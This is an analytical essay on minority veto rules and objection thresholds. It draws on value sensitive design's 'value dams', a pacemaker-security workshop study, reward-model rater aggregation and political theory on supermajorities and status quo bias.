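# Costs and abuses of minority veto rules, in collective decisions and in AI training

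## Minority veto rules, majority rule and the "value dam" in technology design

A minority veto rule lets a stated share of a group, smaller than half, block an option. The old argument for such rules is that a majority can outvote a small group every time the two disagree, and a veto lets the small group stop at least the decisions that would hurt it most. The argument against them is that the same power can preserve bad arrangements, reward people who exaggerate their objections, and stop every proposal when two opposed groups both hold it. Legislatures and international bodies have faced these problems for centuries. Technology designers met them more recently, when some began to discard any design that a small share of the affected people strongly opposed. Developers of AI models face a similar choice about minority vetoes whenever the people who judge a model's answers disagree.

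The most familiar vetoes belong to an office or a seat. A president can refuse to sign a bill, and each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a resolution alone. Under a minority veto rule, any large enough group can block a decision, whoever its members are. American federal law-making has both forms. The president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with two thirds of each chamber, so slightly more than a third of either chamber can then keep the bill from becoming law.

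### The parts of a decision rule

A full description of a minority veto rule states whose objections count, what share of those people can block an option, and what happens if they block every option.

The percentage of people who object depends on who is counted. Three objectors make up 12.5% of a committee of 24 but only 3% of a meeting of 100, so a convenor can get round a 10% veto by inviting more people, without persuading anybody.

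The objection threshold, q, is the share of people needed to block an option. If o(x) is the share who object to option x, then x is blocked when o(x) is at least q. Some rules instead require o(x) to be more than q, and in a small group that difference can decide a case.

The default outcome is what happens if every proposal is rejected. In politics it is usually the status quo, so the old law stays in force. In a design project it may be last year's product, or no product. People who argue about vetoes often leave the default unstated, which is a mistake, because making no decision always means choosing the default.

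Familiar voting rules can be placed on one scale by the number of opponents needed to block a proposal. If passing requires a share s in favour, any share of opponents greater than 1 − s can block. For a group of 24 in which everyone votes for or against, the scale is as follows.

| Rule | What an option needs | Opponents who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 13 in favour | 12 |
| Two-thirds supermajority | 16 in favour | 9 |
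| Three-quarters supermajority | 18 in favour | 7 |
| Objection threshold of 10% | fewer than 10% objecting | 3 |
| Unanimity | 24 in favour | 1 |

Among these rules, blocking a proposal takes the most people under simple majority and only one under unanimity. The parliament of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth required unanimity in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so a single member could stop a bill. An objection threshold can be set anywhere between these two extremes, and the lower it is, the more often the default prevails.

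The scale does not show whether a rule counts support or objections. Majority and supermajority rules count support, so when they require a share of the whole group, an indifferent person has the same effect as a person who votes no. An objection threshold counts only objections, so indifference does not block an option. Suppose that 6 of the 24 people favour a proposal, 16 are indifferent and 2 strongly object. The proposal falls short of a majority of members but passes a 10% objection threshold, because only 8.3% object. If 21 favour it and 3 strongly object, it passes a three-quarters supermajority with 87.5% support but fails the 10% threshold, because 12.5% object. The result under an objection threshold also depends on how strong an objection must be to count, a question that does not arise when people simply vote yes or no.

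An objection threshold removes options but cannot choose one by itself. Several options may remain, including some that nobody much wants, so a complete procedure also needs a step that ranks them.

### Value dams and flows

Value sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed from the 1990s on, includes a procedure of this kind. The approach asks designers to consider human values such as privacy, autonomy and trust from the start of a project. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, describe three types of investigation that designers carry out in turn and repeat. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify the stakeholders and the values involved. In the empirical one, they ask the stakeholders, and in the technical one, they examine how a given design supports or undermines the values. Stakeholders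 include both the people who use the technology (direct stakeholders) and those who are affected by it without using it (indirect stakeholders).

Designers have to build something even when stakeholders disagree. *Value Tensions in Design* (Miller, Friedman and colleagues, 2007) describes this problem in a project with a large software company on a shared knowledge base and code repository for its employees. An employee who asked a question there might reveal ignorance to colleagues, while one who answered might want credit. Reputation, privacy and awareness of other people's work conflicted, and *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), in a short review of the field, cites a corporate groupware system as a case in which stakeholders held conflicting views on similar values. The designers had to decide on features, such as whether employees could post anonymously, and on company policy, such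 as whether contributions would earn a reward at the annual performance review.

Their method for narrowing such choices is called value dams and flows. As Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014) describe it in *CPS: Beyond Usability*, designers first remove every option to which a threshold percentage of stakeholders strongly object (the value dams). They then pick out the remaining options that many stakeholders favour (the value flows). In *Parenting From the Pocket*, Czeskis and colleagues (2010) applied the method to mobile-phone safety applications for teenagers, using it to identify conditions under which an application should not collect certain data about a teenager and pass it to the parents.

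The most morally important feature of dams and flows is that it considers support only after ruling out options that meet the objection threshold, so no amount of support can rescue them. Suppose 85% of stakeholders like one design and 12% cannot accept it, while 35% like another and 4% cannot accept it. A vote between the two would almost certainly favour the first, but dams and flows with a 10% threshold selects the second. Whether that is a good result depends on why the 12% object, which the method does not take into account. It gives a religious prohibition the same weight as a mild distaste that someone has overstated on a questionnaire.

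The method does not set a specific threshold. Denning and colleagues refer to a threshold percentage without giving a number, and Chen and Zhu refer to a small percentage. Researchers who apply the method have used a rule of thumb of roughly 7 to 10%, and the method's developers treat the choice of a suitable figure as an open research question. The method also does not specify how many people count as "many" in the second step. In a workshop of 24 people, it takes two objectors to stop a design at a 7% threshold and three at 10%.

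The method also leaves open which stakeholders to count. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) points out that in theory every human being could be an indirect stakeholder of some technology. Value sensitive design therefore focuses on people whom the technology will significantly affect, but researchers still choose whom to prioritise, and unexamined intuitions about that choice have harmed communities that were already marginal. This discretion matters more for a veto rule than for an ordinary survey, because leaving out a small group with a strong objection removes a value dam, while it would change a survey average only slightly.

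### Twenty-four medical providers and six ways to secure an implant

Denning and colleagues' study of security for pacemakers and implantable defibrillators is one of the more detailed applications of the value dam, and it reports enough numbers to work out the effect of a threshold on real answers. Modern devices communicate by radio, at distances of up to five metres, so that doctors can read their records and change their settings without an operation. Researchers had shown in 2008 and again in 2011 that an unauthorised person could do the same. A password is the obvious remedy, but a patient may arrive unconscious at an emergency department in another city when the only cardiologist who knows the password cannot be reached. Engineers cannot settle this conflict between security and safety alone.

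The team held three workshops in the United States, one on the west coast with ten participants and two on the east coast with seven each. The 24 participants were aged 28 to 64, and each received $200 for a two-hour session. They included cardiologists, cardiology nurses, an anaesthetist, an emergency physician, medical residents, a venture capitalist and a representative of a device manufacturer. The roles listed in the paper account for 19 of the 24. The researchers recruited participants through existing contacts and those contacts' suggestions, so the group was not a random sample.

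After some preliminary exercises a researcher presented six early concepts for controlling access to an implant, one at a time:

- A medical alert bracelet with the password engraved on the inside.
- A centralised database from which medical centres could obtain a temporary password.
- A tattoo that encodes the password in ink visible only under ultraviolet light.
- A battery-powered wristband that stops unauthorised equipment from communicating with the implant. Once the wristband comes off, the implant accepts any programmer (the machine that doctors use to read and adjust it). The wristband also sounds an alarm near strong magnets and calls 911 in a cardiac emergency.
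- Proximity equipment, which a provider has to hold against the patient's body.
- A "criticality-aware" implant that uses heart rhythm, movement and location to detect a likely emergency and then opens itself to any programmer.

Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about each concept right after seeing it. After seeing all six, they answered four more questions on paper: which concepts, if any, they liked, disliked, would recommend for future use, and would recommend against. They could name as many as they wanted. The table gives the percentages and the head-counts inferred from the last column.

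| Concept | Like | Dislike | Recommend | Recommend against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracelet with password | 29% | 46% | 21% | 33% (8 people) |
| Centralised database | 38% | 21% | 25% | 25% (6) |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | 17% | 54% | 13% | 50% (12) |
| Wristband | 58% | 17% | 46% | 13% (3) |
| Proximity equipment | 38% | 25% | 38% | 21% (5) |
| Criticality-aware implant | 38% | 42% | 33% | 38% (9) |

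The wristband did best on every question and the tattoo worst. Providers liked the wristband because removing it guarantees access and because it gives patients a part in their own care. They disliked the tattoo for practical reasons (blood or injury might obscure it, and the ultraviolet lamp might be missing or broken) and because some patients have religious or cultural objections to tattoos. Their main complaint about the criticality-aware implant was that it might fail to recognise an emergency and deny access. At least half of the participants neither recommended the database nor recommended against it, so under a rule that counts only objections, none of them would count against it.

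Denning and colleagues departed a little from their own definition. They treated as flows the concepts that many participants liked and very few disliked, and as dams those that few liked and many disliked. Under the strict method, liking has no bearing on whether an option is a dam. They also deliberately required less opposition to call a concept problematic than satisfaction to call it well-liked, out of respect for stakeholders who might be in the minority. On this basis they suggested avoiding the tattoo, the bracelet and the criticality-aware implant. They gave no cut-off, but 33% of participants recommended against the bracelet and 25% against the database, which they did not suggest avoiding. This implies a threshold somewhere between the two, about three times the rule of thumb. A practice that its users describe as protecting minorities can therefore, in a given project, require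 a minority of a quarter or more to rule out an option.

The same study shows that the outcome depends on whose objections are counted. An earlier project had interviewed 13 patients with implants about a similar set of concepts and recommended offering three of them together: the proximity equipment, the wristband and the ultraviolet tattoo. Half the providers recommended against the tattoo, and Denning and colleagues accordingly cautioned against it, even though it would be on the patients' skin. No patient disliked the proximity equipment, but a quarter of the providers did. If only providers were counted, a 20% threshold on dislikes would remove it. If patients and providers were counted as a single group, about a sixth would object and the equipment would survive. Merging the groups dilutes the objections of the smaller one, here the patients, so it is less fair than it looks. A designer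 could also count each group separately and let either of them block an option, which protects both groups but removes more options.

### What the threshold does to the six concepts

Denning and colleagues set no numerical threshold, so the analysis below, which is this report's own, shows which concepts would remain at different values of q. It uses their "recommend against" column as a proxy for strong objection and rejects a concept when the share against it is at least q. The proxy is imperfect. A provider may recommend against a concept only because they think another is better, and the researchers never asked providers which concepts they would find unacceptable.

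| Threshold | Objectors needed | Concepts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 of 24 | none |
| 15% | 4 | wristband |
| 25% | 6 | wristband, proximity equipment |
| 30% | 8 | the same, and the database |
| 35% | 9 | the same, and the bracelet |
| 40% | 10 | all but the tattoo |
| more than half | 13 | all six |

At a 10% threshold, the highest that researchers have used, every concept is rejected. The wristband is rejected because three of the 24 participants objected to it, although 14 liked it and every other concept drew more opposition. If one of those three had answered the questionnaire differently, the share against the wristband would have been 8.3%, and it would have been the only concept left. This happened without organised opposition between camps, which would make the rejection of every concept much more likely.

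Exactly six people, a quarter of the group, recommended against the database. So at a 25% threshold it is rejected if a quarter of the group can block, and survives if blocking takes more than a quarter. For the proximity equipment, the paper's text gives 17% in one place but its table of results gives 21%, a difference of one person. Using the lower figure would not change any of the rows above.

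The choice of threshold makes no difference to the final decision over most of the range. At any threshold above 13%, the wristband avoids the veto, and the second step selects it because it is the concept that most people liked. A plain count of likes would also have selected it. The method is meant for options with wide support and a determined minority against them, but none of the six concepts fits that description. The criticality-aware implant comes nearest, with 38% for and 42% against, but that is a divided group rather than a majority opposed by a minority. The study therefore illustrates the arithmetic of value dams well but provides little evidence on whether a veto improves decisions.

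Small numbers are also a problem when the people consulted stand in for a larger population. A committee that decides for itself has no sampling error, because its members are the whole population. But a designer who consults 24 providers wants to know about providers in general. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, 3 objectors would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true share anywhere from about 3% to about 32%, so the designer could not tell whether the option was above or below a 10% threshold.

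So far the exercise has treated all six concepts as new proposals, but a veto usually blocks changes and leaves existing arrangements in place. The proximity equipment is the concept closest to present practice, although hospitals would have to buy new equipment. Suppose the designers exempted it as the default. A 10% rule would then keep the proximity equipment, which 21% of providers recommended against, and block the wristband, which 13% recommended against. The group would end up with the option that fewer people liked, fewer recommended and more opposed. This could happen even if every provider acted in good faith and the rule worked as written, because one option was exempt from the test that the others had to pass.

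### Raters, majority labels and reward models

Developers of AI models also collect judgments from groups of raters, people who label data or compare a model's answers, usually for pay. In the simplest arrangement, several raters look at the same item, such as a comment from an internet forum, and each marks it as offensive or not. Training a model is easier with one answer per item, so the developer often applies majority rule and keeps only the answer most raters gave, called a majority-aggregated label. If three of five raters find a comment harmless and two find it offensive, the training data label it "harmless" and omit the other two judgments.

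To train a model on people's preferences, a developer has raters read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. In a common formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. If eight raters in ten prefer A, the formula puts A's score about 1.4 points above B's. The developer then adjusts the main model to produce answers with high scores.

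A reward model is therefore not always strictly a majority vote. If the developer keeps every rater's choice, an eight-to-two split produces a smaller score gap than a nine-to-one split. If the developer first reduces each pair to the majority's choice, the two splits look the same. Either way, for a single pair of answers, the one that more raters prefer scores higher, and the minority can at most narrow its lead. The comparison also doesn't record whether raters found either answer acceptable. The gap is 1.4 points whether the two raters who chose B found A slightly clumsy or degrading.

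In terms of decision rules, the voters are the raters the developer hired, and about half of them must object to block something. An objection threshold would lower that share. The developer would separately have to decide where to apply it, because disagreement disappears at several stages of training.

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) described value dams to people who build chatbots in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, a paper by researchers at Facebook AI Research, Heriot-Watt University and other institutions. They considered whether and how researchers should release a conversational model that might insult its users, agree with hateful remarks or give dangerous medical advice. They recommended value sensitive design for thinking through such decisions, and explained that dams remove possibilities that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. They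 discussed the method as an aid to design and release decisions rather than as a way to combine raters' labels.

They also compared the procedure to constrained optimisation, a standard technique in machine learning. If f(x) is the share of people who favour an option and o(x) the share who strongly object, dams and flows amounts to maximising f(x) subject to o(x) < q, where q is the limit on strong objections. Engineers just as often subtract a penalty instead and maximise f(x) − λ·o(x), where λ is the weight of an objection relative to an endorsement. With λ = 2, a design that 85% favour and 12% oppose scores 61, and one that 35% favour and 4% oppose scores 27, so the penalty selects the popular design, while a 10% constraint rejects it. Enough support can outweigh objections under a penalty, but not under a constraint once they reach the limit. Unlike a penalty, a constraint may also rule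 out every option, as a 10% limit did with the six implant concepts, and whoever wrote it must then loosen it or fall back on a default.

Which of the two is right for a chatbot depends on whether benefits to many people can justify harm to a few. Dinan and colleagues give the example of an artificial companion that comforts millions of people and harms a handful. A utilitarian would weigh the total comfort against the total harm, while someone who starts from rights would want to protect the handful first. A value dam is one way to write that priority into a procedure.

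In the same paper, Dinan and colleagues note that people judge risks by mental shortcuts, weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, and are unlikely to accept even a small risk for a large benefit. These tendencies differ between groups. In surveys they cite, white men rated similar behaviours as less risky than women and non-white men did. Such a difference matters under majority rule mainly when opinion is almost evenly split, but under a 10% threshold it can decide far more lopsided cases, because replacing a few panel members may be enough to push the share of objectors over the threshold.

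## What a veto protects, and why it favours the existing state of affairs

A vote counts how many people favour a proposal but not how much each of them would gain or lose. Suppose a town of 100 people votes on a new road. Ninety of them would save £10 a year each, while the other ten own shops on the old route and would lose £500 a year each. The town would give up £5,000 a year to gain £900, and the proposal would pass by 90 votes to 10. This can happen even if no voter is malicious or badly informed, because each supporter gains a little from the road and the ballot doesn't record that each shopkeeper would lose fifty times as much.

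A 10% objection threshold would let the shopkeepers stop the road. This protection is the strongest argument for a minority veto, especially if the same people lose every time. Where alliances shift from one issue to the next, someone who loses over roads may win over schools, and the losses roughly even out. But a group that differs from its neighbours in religion, language or livelihood may lose every vote that matters to it. A list of protected rights would help such a group against harms its drafters foresaw, but a veto also covers unforeseen harms, because the group decides when to use it.

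A veto can also protect people who have little to lose. If ninety people stood to gain £500 each from the road and ten to lose £10 each, the ten could still block it, because a veto threshold, like a majority vote, is based on the number of people on each side and not on how much each would gain or lose. Counting only strong objections would distinguish this case from one in which the ten had a lot to lose, but only if people did not exaggerate their losses. So a veto improves on majority rule only if most of the people who use it have a lot to lose.

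### The cost of requiring more consent

*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* by the economists Buchanan and Tullock (1962), trein the choice of a decision rule as a problem of cost. Buchanan and Tullock imagined someone choosing a rule for a group of N people without knowing which side that person would be on in later disputes. The rule is the number of members, K, who must agree before the group can act, and K affects two kinds of cost.

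External costs are the losses that other people's decisions impose on the person choosing the rule. They are highest when any single member can commit the whole group. For example, if each resident could order repairs to their own street at public expense, the town would spend far too much on roads. External costs fall as K, the number of consents required, rises, because each extra consent blocks some decisions that the person would have opposed. They reach zero at unanimity, because the person can then refuse anything harmful.

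Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of members who must agree, and steeply near unanimity. A group that needs only half its members can turn to someone else when one of them makes exorbitant demands. When everyone must agree, the group loses that option, so each member can gain by holding out for better terms.

The best rule is the K that minimises the sum of the two costs. In an invented example with a group of ten, the expected external cost is 12 × (10 − K) and the decision-making cost is K². The total is lowest at K = 6, where it is 48 + 36 = 84. If the losses at stake are a third larger, so that the external cost is 16 × (10 − K), the best rule rises to K = 8. If there were no decision-making costs, a rational person would always want unanimity, as Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Rule of Unanimity*. If only decision-making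 costs mattered, the best rule would be dictatorship, as they point out in *The Costs of Decision-Making*.

Majority rule has no special place in this scheme, since there is no obvious reason for either cost to change abruptly at one half. The appropriate threshold depends on how much a bad decision could harm someone. Where a group could take away established property or personal rights, Buchanan and Tullock expect a rational person to insist on near-unanimity. Their example is municipal zoning, where changing the permitted use of a plot may require near-consensus among the neighbouring owners. They mention the "20 per cent protest rule", which comes close to an objection threshold. In its usual form, if the owners of 20% of the nearby land protest, the city council needs a supermajority to approve the change.

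Buchanan and Tullock assume that people cannot foresee which coalition they will belong to, and they concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting racial, religious or class blocs, one of which starts with a clear advantage. A minority would most want a veto in such a society. Their analysis also treats action and inaction differently. The external-cost curve falls to zero at unanimity because it includes only harm from decisions that the group takes. Someone who needs the group to act, and cannot get everyone to agree, is also worse off, but Buchanan and Tullock count that loss under the costs of deciding, as the value of bargains that people never make.

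### Being overruled and being blocked

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, considered two ways a committee member can lose. The member can be overruled, when the group adopts a policy the member opposes, or blocked, when the group fails to adopt one the member favours. Rae counted both as equally bad and looked for the rule under which a typical member would suffer them least often. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that this is simple majority rule, provided that members know nothing about their future preferences and vote independently of one another.

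A committee of five, in which each member is independently and equally likely to favour or oppose a proposal, shows why. Under majority rule, a member who favours the proposal is blocked when at most one of the other four agrees, which happens in 5 of the 16 ways those four can vote. Since the member favours the proposal half the time, the chance of being blocked is 5/32, or 16%. The chance of being overruled is the same. The table gives the chances for all five possible rules.

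| Votes needed to pass | Overruled | Blocked | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| 2 of 5 | 34% | 3% | 38% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 34% | 38% |
| 5 of 5 (unanimity) | 0% | 47% | 47% |

Under unanimity, no member can have a policy imposed on them, but the policies they want are blocked much more often. In a committee of five, a member dislikes the outcome 47% of the time, exactly as often as when any single member can impose a policy on the rest. Majority rule never disappoints more than two of the five on a single vote, while every other rule can disappoint three or more.

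Most defenders of vetoes would reject the assumption that the two losses are equally bad. Suppose that being overruled is w times as bad as being blocked. The expected loss, in units of 1/32, is then 5 + 5w under majority rule, 11 + w when four of five must agree, and 15 under unanimity. Four-of-five is better than majority rule once w exceeds 1.5, and unanimity is better than four-of-five once w exceeds 4. When w is below two thirds, even majority rule is too strict, and it would be better to let two of the five members act. Such rules exist where one decision to act does not exclude another. For example, four of the nine justices of the United States Supreme Court can have the Court hear a case.

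The dispute over vetoes is therefore largely about w, that is, whether harm from action is worse than harm from inaction. Harm from action is often worse, since some actions are irreversible and people make plans around what they already have. A demolished house is gone, for example, while a decision not to demolish it can be revisited next year. But for someone who can legally be enslaved or who cannot vote, a blocked reform is far worse than almost anything a new law is likely to do. Rae suggests that a conservative, meaning someone who resists change on principle, would give unwanted change more weight than unwanted stability. He also describes a council whose three chambers each needed a two-thirds majority and all had to agree, which he calls a fine protection against doctrinal error if the existing doctrine is entirely correct.

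The theorem also depends on members voting independently. In a footnote, Rae observes that three of the five can do better by settling each issue by majority among themselves and then voting as a bloc. Each of the three then gets their way 75% of the time instead of 69%. By the same calculation, the other two get their way only 50% of the time, because their votes no longer affect the outcome. If the committee requires four votes, the bloc needs at least one outsider to pass a proposal. The outsiders then get their way 62.5% of the time and the bloc's members 69%. The average over all five rises slightly, from 65% to 66%, even with w = 1. Unanimity would leave the outsiders at 62.5% and reduce the bloc's members to 56%. So when a fixed majority exists, a moderate veto can beat majority rule on Rae's own test, but a unanimity requirement does not.

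### Neutrality, and two kinds of status quo bias

The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Decisiveness**: every pattern of votes produces a result, which may be a tie.
- **Anonymity**: the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots.
- **Neutrality**: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
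- **Positive responsiveness**: if an option is winning or tied and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

A minority veto breaks neutrality because it does not treat the options alike. Suppose 100 people choose between an old law and a new one, and the new one needs 60 votes. If 55 favour the new law and 45 the old, the old law stays. If all 100 switch sides, the old law still stays. The group could restore neutrality by requiring 60 votes for either law, but then a 55–45 split would produce no winner, and something other than the votes would have to settle the matter. An extra supporter for either side would make no difference, which breaks positive responsiveness.

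A supermajority rule still satisfies anonymity, since each person has one vote and it doesn't matter who casts it. In practice, though, a rule that favours one option also favours the people who like that option. If 45 of the 100 are content with the old law, the rule gives them an advantage.

May's theorem does not show that breaking neutrality is wrong. Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules* accepts that a supermajority rule favours one option and replies that this calls only for a justification, which can often be given. If special interests push spending bills through too easily, for example, a three-fifths requirement may offset their influence. Constitutional provisions are hard to repeal, so it makes sense to demand more of them before they pass. The article compares this to a person who tends to overeat and so makes it a little harder for themselves to eat. I find no flaw in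 this as logic, but it

 leaves the burden of proof with whoever wants the veto, and a justification for one kind of decision does not carry over to others. An argument about spending bills gives no reason to require 60% for a civil rights law.

This built-in advantage for the default differs from what William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named "status quo bias" in 1988. In their experiments, people chose an option more often when the questionnaire presented it as what they already had. That bias comes from the voters and can affect the result under any rule, including majority rule, whereas a veto favours the default even when every voter is impartial. In the cardiac-implant data, the existing type of equipment was saved by its exemption from a 10% threshold, which did not require any provider to feel attached to it. The default need not be old. If a chatbot refuses whenever raters block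 every answer, refusal has the same advantage.

The two biases can add up. Suppose 62 of 100 voters would prefer a new law on its merits, but five of them stay with the old one because it is familiar. The remaining 57 are enough to pass it under majority rule, but not under a rule that requires 60 votes.

### Positions that no vote can change

A simple example shows the effect on a range of policies. In a group of 100, members hold positions 1 to 100 on a single scale, such as the level of a tax, and each prefers policies closer to their own position. A change needs 60 votes.

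If the tax is at 40, the 60 members at positions 41 to 100 will all vote to raise it by one, and the change passes. At 41, only 59 members want it higher, so it can't be raised. In the other direction, 60 members want to lower a tax of 61, but only 59 want to lower a tax of 60. A tax anywhere from 41 to 60 therefore cannot be changed, and where it sits in that range depends on where it started. The range widens quickly as the number of votes required increases.

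| Votes needed | Policies that cannot change | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50 to 51 | 2 |
| 60 | 41 to 60 | 20 |
| 67 | 34 to 67 | 34 |
| 91 (ten opponents can block) | 10 to 91 | 82 |

The last row overstates the effect of a 10% objection threshold, because people who would vote against a small change may not object to it strongly. But the locked range can also persist when opinions change. If the tax is at 50 and every member's position moves up by eight, 58 members want a higher tax, but the tax stays at 50.

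Schwartzberg's *Counting the Many* describes a 2005 vote in British Columbia on a new electoral system. A citizens' assembly, whose members were selected almost at random, had proposed it after spending months studying the province's existing system. The government required 60% of the provincial vote and a majority in 60% of the districts. The proposal won in 77 of 79 districts but received 57.7% of the provincial vote, so the old system stayed.

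A veto preserves a law's wording but not necessarily its effects. A privacy law written for paper files has different consequences once computers can search millions of records. Technology may change the balance that people relied on a supermajority rule to preserve, and the same rule may then stop them from restoring it.

### Why not everyone can have a right of refusal

Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, argues that every decision rule must impose something on someone, including unanimity, which its defenders sometimes present as the one exception.

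1. On any issue, a community has to live under some policy. If it passes no new law, it lives under the old one, so inaction is also a choice of policy.
2. Policies on the same issue exclude one another. A compromise is one more policy, and adopting it excludes the rest.
3. People sometimes disagree about which policy they want.
4. When they do, at least one of them will live under a policy that they reject, whichever policy that is.
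5. No decision rule can therefore guarantee that everyone lives only under policies they have accepted.

The second premise looks doubtful for decisions that allow several outcomes at once. A country can award a medal to one hero without denying it to another. Rae replies that the real alternatives are complete lists of recipients. With ten candidates there are 1,024 possible lists, and choosing one excludes the other 1,023.

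Unanimity therefore gives people a right to refuse changes but not to refuse what already exists. In Rae's example, it entitles the owner of 27 fur coats to keep the last one rather than help feed someone else's sick child, and it gives the child's parent no veto over the present distribution.

The argument refutes the claim that a veto imposes nothing, but it does not show that the two kinds of imposition are equally bad. Someone can accept all five steps and still prefer a veto because they think w is high. Rae acknowledges that other decision rules also impose policies on people who oppose them.

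### Whether majority rule protects minorities better

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, argues that majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any stricter rule. He defines protection as the ability to overturn a bad outcome. A minority needs allies to do this, and it needs fewer of them when a change requires fewer votes.

He illustrates the point with eight voters in three camps, two with three members and one with two. When a change requires five votes, any two camps can pass it, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. Raising the requirement to six removes all the smallest camp's influence, because the two larger camps can pass a change together and neither can pass one with only the smallest camp's support. At seven, the smallest camp gains a veto, because the other two have only six votes between them. The same holds for any objection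 threshold. A rule that lets 10% of a group block a proposal does not help a minority of 6%, and may strengthen a larger minority that opposes the smaller one.

McGann's general argument starts with people choosing a voting rule without knowing what they will want or what the existing policy will be. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he assumes that they want the worst situation they might face to be as good as possible. Each person faces some outcomes that they could not form a large enough coalition to overturn. Requiring more votes can only add to those outcomes, so it can never make the worst of them better. The best choice is therefore the lowest requirement that cannot produce contradictory decisions, which is a simple majority.

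The proof is valid, but it uses a narrow idea of protection. Majority rule makes it easy to overturn a bad outcome, and equally easy for others to take away a good one. The shopkeepers on the old road wanted to keep what they had and had no bad outcome to overturn. The proof also shows only that a winning coalition could exist, not that anyone would want to join it.

McGann answers that majorities are unstable. If a governing coalition threatens something vital to an excluded group, the group can offer one of the coalition's members very good terms on other issues in return for a concession on the vital one. The threat of such offers encourages a coalition to treat outsiders decently. It also makes refusing all compromise risky, because the others can agree without the person who refuses. Under a strict supermajority rule, refusing may be the best strategy. McGann cites an experiment by Laing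 and Slotznick (1987) in which blocking minorities defended a policy they would have liked to change, because they feared what further changes might follow.

This works in a parliament that decides many issues and has several parties willing to deal with one another. McGann points to the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries, whose parliaments are elected by proportional representation, decide by majority and are stable. These countries are good evidence that majority rule need not lead to chaos, but weaker evidence that it protects minorities, since they differ from other countries in many respects. The mechanism fails where a minority is so disliked that no party will deal with it. It is absent where people decide one question at a time, as voters in a referendum and paid raters labelling items do, because they cannot trade votes across issues.

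### Unequal votes and powerful minorities

The political theorist Schwartzberg objects to supermajority rules even when they work as intended. She argues that democracy presumes citizens' judgments are of equal merit, including their judgments about their own interests, and that respecting people equally means giving those judgments equal weight. A supermajority rule gives more weight to those who favour the status quo. If a law needs 60% of the vote, each opponent counts for as much as one and a half supporters. She concludes that majority rule should be the norm and that any departure needs a special reason. She allows that there may be one for jury trials and for a small set of civil and political rights.

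In "Constitutionalism under Complex Majoritarianism", the last chapter of *Counting the Many*, Schwartzberg (2014) answers the usual defences of supermajority rules, which are that they keep institutions stable, build consensus and protect vulnerable minorities. She replies that stability also preserves injustices that date from when a constitution was written. A proposal's failure to reach 60% does not show that people agree on the existing law, although the rule treats that law as if they did. A minority large enough to block a constitutional change is at least as likely to be powerful as vulnerable. The size of the advantage the rule gives existing law is also arbitrary, because no principle picks out 60% rather than 65%.

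Schwartzberg's own examples show both sides of the problem. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the United States Constitution, had the approval of 35 of the required 38 states by 1977. It failed in 1982, short by seven votes across three state senates. In California in 2008, a 52.3% majority was enough to take away same-sex couples' right to marry, which the state's supreme court had recognised less than six months earlier. A 60% requirement would have preserved that right. But Schwartzberg warns same-sex couples that the same requirement would have kept them from winning the right by popular vote if the court had ruled against them.

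History supports her point about power. In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) count slaveholders and later the defenders of racial segregation in the American South among the main beneficiaries of limits on majorities. The best-known American defence of minority vetoes came from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina politician. Rae notes that Calhoun developed his theory when his region was losing ground in federal policy. Southern senators later used the filibuster against civil rights bills, since it lets a minority prevent a vote by prolonging debate.

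Outgoing dictatorships have also secured such protections for themselves. In Chile's first election after military rule, the centre-left coalition won 55% of the vote and 22 of the 39 elected seats in the Senate, but nine senators appointed by the old regime gave its conservative allies a majority. In Thailand in 2023, parties with 312 of the 500 elected seats could not install their candidate as prime minister, because 250 senators appointed by the military also voted. Strictly, these are not minority veto rules, because the power to block came from particular seats and was not available to any large enough minority. They do show that those already in power tend to have the bargaining power when a country writes its rules.

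This evidence doesn't show how often vetoes are used well or badly. Levitsky and Ziblatt chose cases to illustrate an argument, and a harmful law that nobody proposed because it would have been blocked leaves little trace. They want courts and demanding amendment procedures to protect individual liberties and fair elections from majorities, while majorities decide elections and ordinary laws. A high threshold alone is not enough to provide that protection, since Hungary's Fidesz party won a parliamentary supermajority in 2010 and used it to impose a new constitution.

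### Stability and the need to plan

The political scientist Barry Weingast defends vetoes for powerful groups on the ground that, without them, those groups may overthrow democracy. His example, as Levitsky and Ziblatt report it, is Chile in 1973, when landowners who feared for their property supported a military coup against an elected socialist government. Levitsky and Ziblatt answer that many countries removed such protections without disaster. Between 1906 and 2009, Norway abolished indirect elections, a rule that over-represented rural areas, and its upper chamber, and it remains among the most stable democracies in the world, as do Denmark, Finland, New Zealand and Sweden. But Levitsky and Ziblatt also list other conditions that make losing an election less frightening to the rich, including strong conservative parties, low inequality and the freedom to move money abroad. Their evidence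 shows that prosperous and fairly equal countries can do without these vetoes, but it doesn't settle what would happen in a country like Chile in 1973.

A more general defence of vetoes is that people need to know what the rules will be. Suppose a company could build a plant that would cost £100 million and earn £30 million a year, so it would take more than three years to recover the money. If elections are held every two years and a new majority could ban the plant, the company may never build it, even if both parties want it built. Stable rules can therefore benefit people on both sides of a dispute, including those who would have voted to change them.

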